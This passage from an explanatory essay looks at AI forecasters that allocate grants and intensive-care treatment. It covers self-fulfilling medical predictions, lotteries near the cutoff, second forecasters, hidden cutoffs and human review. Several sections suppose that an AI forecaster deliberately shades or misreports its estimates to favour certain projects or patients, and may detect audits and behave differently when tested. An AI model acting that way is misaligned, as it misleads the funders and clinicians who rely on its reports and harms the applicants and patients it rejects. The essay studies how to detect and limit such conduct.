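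Research funding can have a similar cycle. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two proposals, one to study news systems in a language with few speakers and one to study a widely used English system. The English project already has data and preliminary results, so reviewers can reasonably call it more feasible. If they do so every time, the smaller language remains poorly studied because it lacks earlier research.

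### A harmful model can look accurate

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients. If the model predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that using a model can harm patients, and that this harm can raise the model's AUC.

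In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps treating only the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds the treatment from the patients it would help. With made-up survival rates and equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the result could look like this:

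| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model | 0.55 | 0.65 |

One patient in ten dies because of the model, and its ranking looks better than before. A model can also look less accurate because it helped people. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent the problem, the model seems to have overestimated the risk, and the hospital may drop it. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss some US school districts that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low. If the help works, those forecasts will also look too pessimistic.

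A change in AUC therefore means little unless one knows whom the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats only those with a good forecast. A higher AUC means harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, and benefit if it used to treat no one.

A calibration check, which compares predicted chances with actual rates, would at first reveal a problem with the radiotherapy model, because it predicted 50% survival for patients of whom only 30% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to outcomes. A loss of calibration may therefore mean that the model has harmed patients or that it has helped them. Retraining the model would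 restore its calibration by lowering the forecast to 30%, and the check would then no longer reveal the problem.

They recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen care teams get the model and others don't, and researchers compare how their patients fare. Such a trial measures the harm directly, whatever its cause. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials can be expensive or unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. They also discuss models that give two conditional forecasts, one with treatment and one without. Ideally, these models need data from randomised trials.

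### Telling a learned error from shading

In these medical examples, the doctors and models made forecasts without shading them, but other people acted on the forecasts, and the results distorted the evidence. The distinction matters because a developer would fix distorted evidence with better data or a trial, but would fix shading by changing the forecaster's incentives or training.

Outcomes alone may not show whether a forecast was correct, mistaken or deliberately misreported. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 9% chance of survival with ECMO. That figure might be correct, or it might be wrong because the model learned from years in which doctors withheld the treatment from such patients. Or the model might estimate 20% and report 9% to keep machines free for others. In all three cases the hospital withholds ECMO, the patients die, and the records look the same.

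As in the experiments on language models, changing the consequences of the forecast can reveal shading. If the hospital lowered its threshold from 10% to 5%, an honest forecast would stay at 9%, whether or not it was correct. A model that was shading just enough to exclude these patients would have to report less than 5% to keep excluding them. With an AI system, researchers can ask about the same patient many times and change only the stated threshold. They don't need to know what happened to the patient, and the test puts no patient at risk. It would miss a model that gives the same false number whatever the threshold, or one that detects the test and behaves differently.

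### Drawing lots near the cutoff

An allocator can accept candidates clearly above the cutoff, reject those clearly below it, and draw lots among the rest. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, mention a Nebraska study in which the highest-ranked students received college aid, the lowest-ranked received none, and those in the middle entered a lottery for it.

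Suppose the foundation funds every application above 52% and gives those between 48% and 52% an even chance. If the forecaster again shades its forecasts by 2 points, half of the favoured battery projects move above the lottery range and half of the desalination projects fall below it. The other half of each still have an even chance. On average, about 12 grants move from desalination to battery projects, instead of 25. The forecaster could still move all 25 by shading its forecasts by just over 4 points, but would lose about four times as much accuracy.

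The lottery also produces outcomes for applications that the foundation would have rejected. These can reveal large errors near the cutoff, but not errors about candidates whom the forecaster has pushed far below the lottery range, like the ECMO patients with a forecast of 0%. Even near the cutoff, a small lottery provides little information. Owen and Varian compared how precisely different designs measure the effect of an award in a simple model where half of the candidates receive it. Drawing lots among all candidates is four times as informative as a strict cutoff. By their formula, drawing lots among only the middle 10% is about 6% more informative than a strict cutoff.

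Under the lottery, an applicant with a 51% forecast, who would otherwise have been certain of a grant, has an even chance. The foundation expects to lose only about half a success from its 100 grants, because the applications in the lottery are so similar. In intensive care, ignoring even a small difference in forecasts could lead to more deaths, so a lottery is harder to justify when the forecasts are reliable.

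Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that lotteries are often fairer than strict rankings. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that someone with a slightly weaker claim to a kidney should have a slightly smaller chance of getting it, rather than no chance. They add that predictions are uncertain, and that a strict ranking makes mistakes about the same people every time.

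Those mistakes add up when many organisations use the same model. According to Jain and colleagues, over 60% of the 100 largest US companies used one supplier's hiring software. If five funders ranked applications with the same model and the same cutoff, all five would reject an applicant just below the cutoff. If each funder instead gave that applicant a 50% chance in a separate lottery, the risk of five rejections would be about 3%.

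The British Academy already awards its small research grants by lottery, and the number of applicants has risen by about 70% since the lottery began. Its fellows first check the quality of each application, and about 60% pass and enter the draw. The lottery doesn't help applicants who fail this check. If an AI system did the check, it could still influence who gets a grant by raising or lowering its estimates for applications near the quality threshold.

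### A second forecaster

Comparing an AI system's estimates with those of a second, separately trained system can reveal a bias before outcomes are known. Suppose the two systems' estimates for the same application typically differ by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to bias. If one system's estimates are biased by 2 points, comparing the two systems on about 200 affected applications would give an 80% chance of detecting it, as long as the auditor knows which kinds of project to compare. An audit based on outcomes would need 4,900 outcomes for the same chance.

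The comparison shows that the systems' forecasts for battery projects differ, but not which system is wrong. It also misses any bias they share. Begin and colleagues found that even models from different developers tend to make similar errors. Two systems trained on the same funder's past grants would both lack outcomes for the applications the funder rejected. Using a zero-sum score would reward forecasters for exposing each other's errors, but only errors that affect the score.

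The downside for applicants depends on what the funder does when the systems disagree. If an application must pass both, each applicant has two chances of being wrongly rejected. Having a person review disagreements avoids this but takes longer.

### Hiding the cutoff and looking for its traces

The foundation could also collect and lock all the estimates before deciding how many grants to award, so that the forecaster doesn't know which applications will be close to the cutoff. To be sure of moving the same 25 grants, the forecaster would then have to shade all 1,000 estimates by 2 points. This would raise the average Brier loss by 0.0004, which is ten times as much as before but still very little. If the foundation funds about 100 projects every year, the forecaster can guess roughly where the cutoff will be. Locking the estimates also doesn't correct unintentional errors that a model has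 learned. Applicants lose little, though a locked estimate can't reflect later news.

Shading aimed at a known cutoff can leave a pattern in the estimates. People sometimes manipulate scores to get past a threshold, as Owen and Varian note, so an auditor might look for an unusual number of estimates just above it. In the battery example, this check would find nothing, because 25 applications fall within 2 points above the cutoff and 25 fall within 2 points below it. But an auditor who sorted these applications by subject would see that the 25 above are all battery projects and the 25 below are all desalination projects.

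An auditor who doesn't know what the forecaster favours has to test many characteristics, such as subject, university or region. With 20 unrelated characteristics and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about one will look suspicious by chance. Checking doesn't harm applicants unless a false alarm delays their grants. Checking also works poorly when the cutoff is hidden, because a forecaster that shifts its forecasts for all battery projects by the same amount leaves no cluster at the cutoff for the auditor to find.

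### Human review

A person who reads an application can catch a gross error, such as an estimate based on a misreading of the project, but can't tell whether an estimate of 49% should have been 51%. Elmer and colleagues gave their experts a scale on which one category covered all chances from just over 25% to 50%, and in 45.7% of the uncertain cases the experts still differed by at least two categories. Reviewers may also share the model's bias, especially if it was trained on their past decisions. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did.

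Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open models score 2,267 UK applications. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, gave scores that had an average rank correlation of 0.17 with funding panels' average scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Panel members also disagreed with one another, and their individual scores had a correlation of only 0.38. Current models may do better, but agreement with experts doesn't show which projects would have succeeded.

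Yusuf suggests that models could help pick out the weakest proposals for quick rejection. If reviewers then read only the remaining proposals, they will never see the ones the model wrongly marked down. They need to read some of the rejected proposals as well, preferably before seeing the model's estimates, so that those estimates don't influence their own.

Expert review takes time that funders are trying to save. UKRI aims to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031, partly through automation. The experts in Elmer and colleagues' study spent 1,032 hours on their reviews, or roughly 40 minutes per case. At that rate, the foundation would need nearly 700 hours to review all 1,000 applications. Reviewing only the 100 nearest the cutoff would take about 70 hours, but it would miss any good project that the model had ranked near the bottom.
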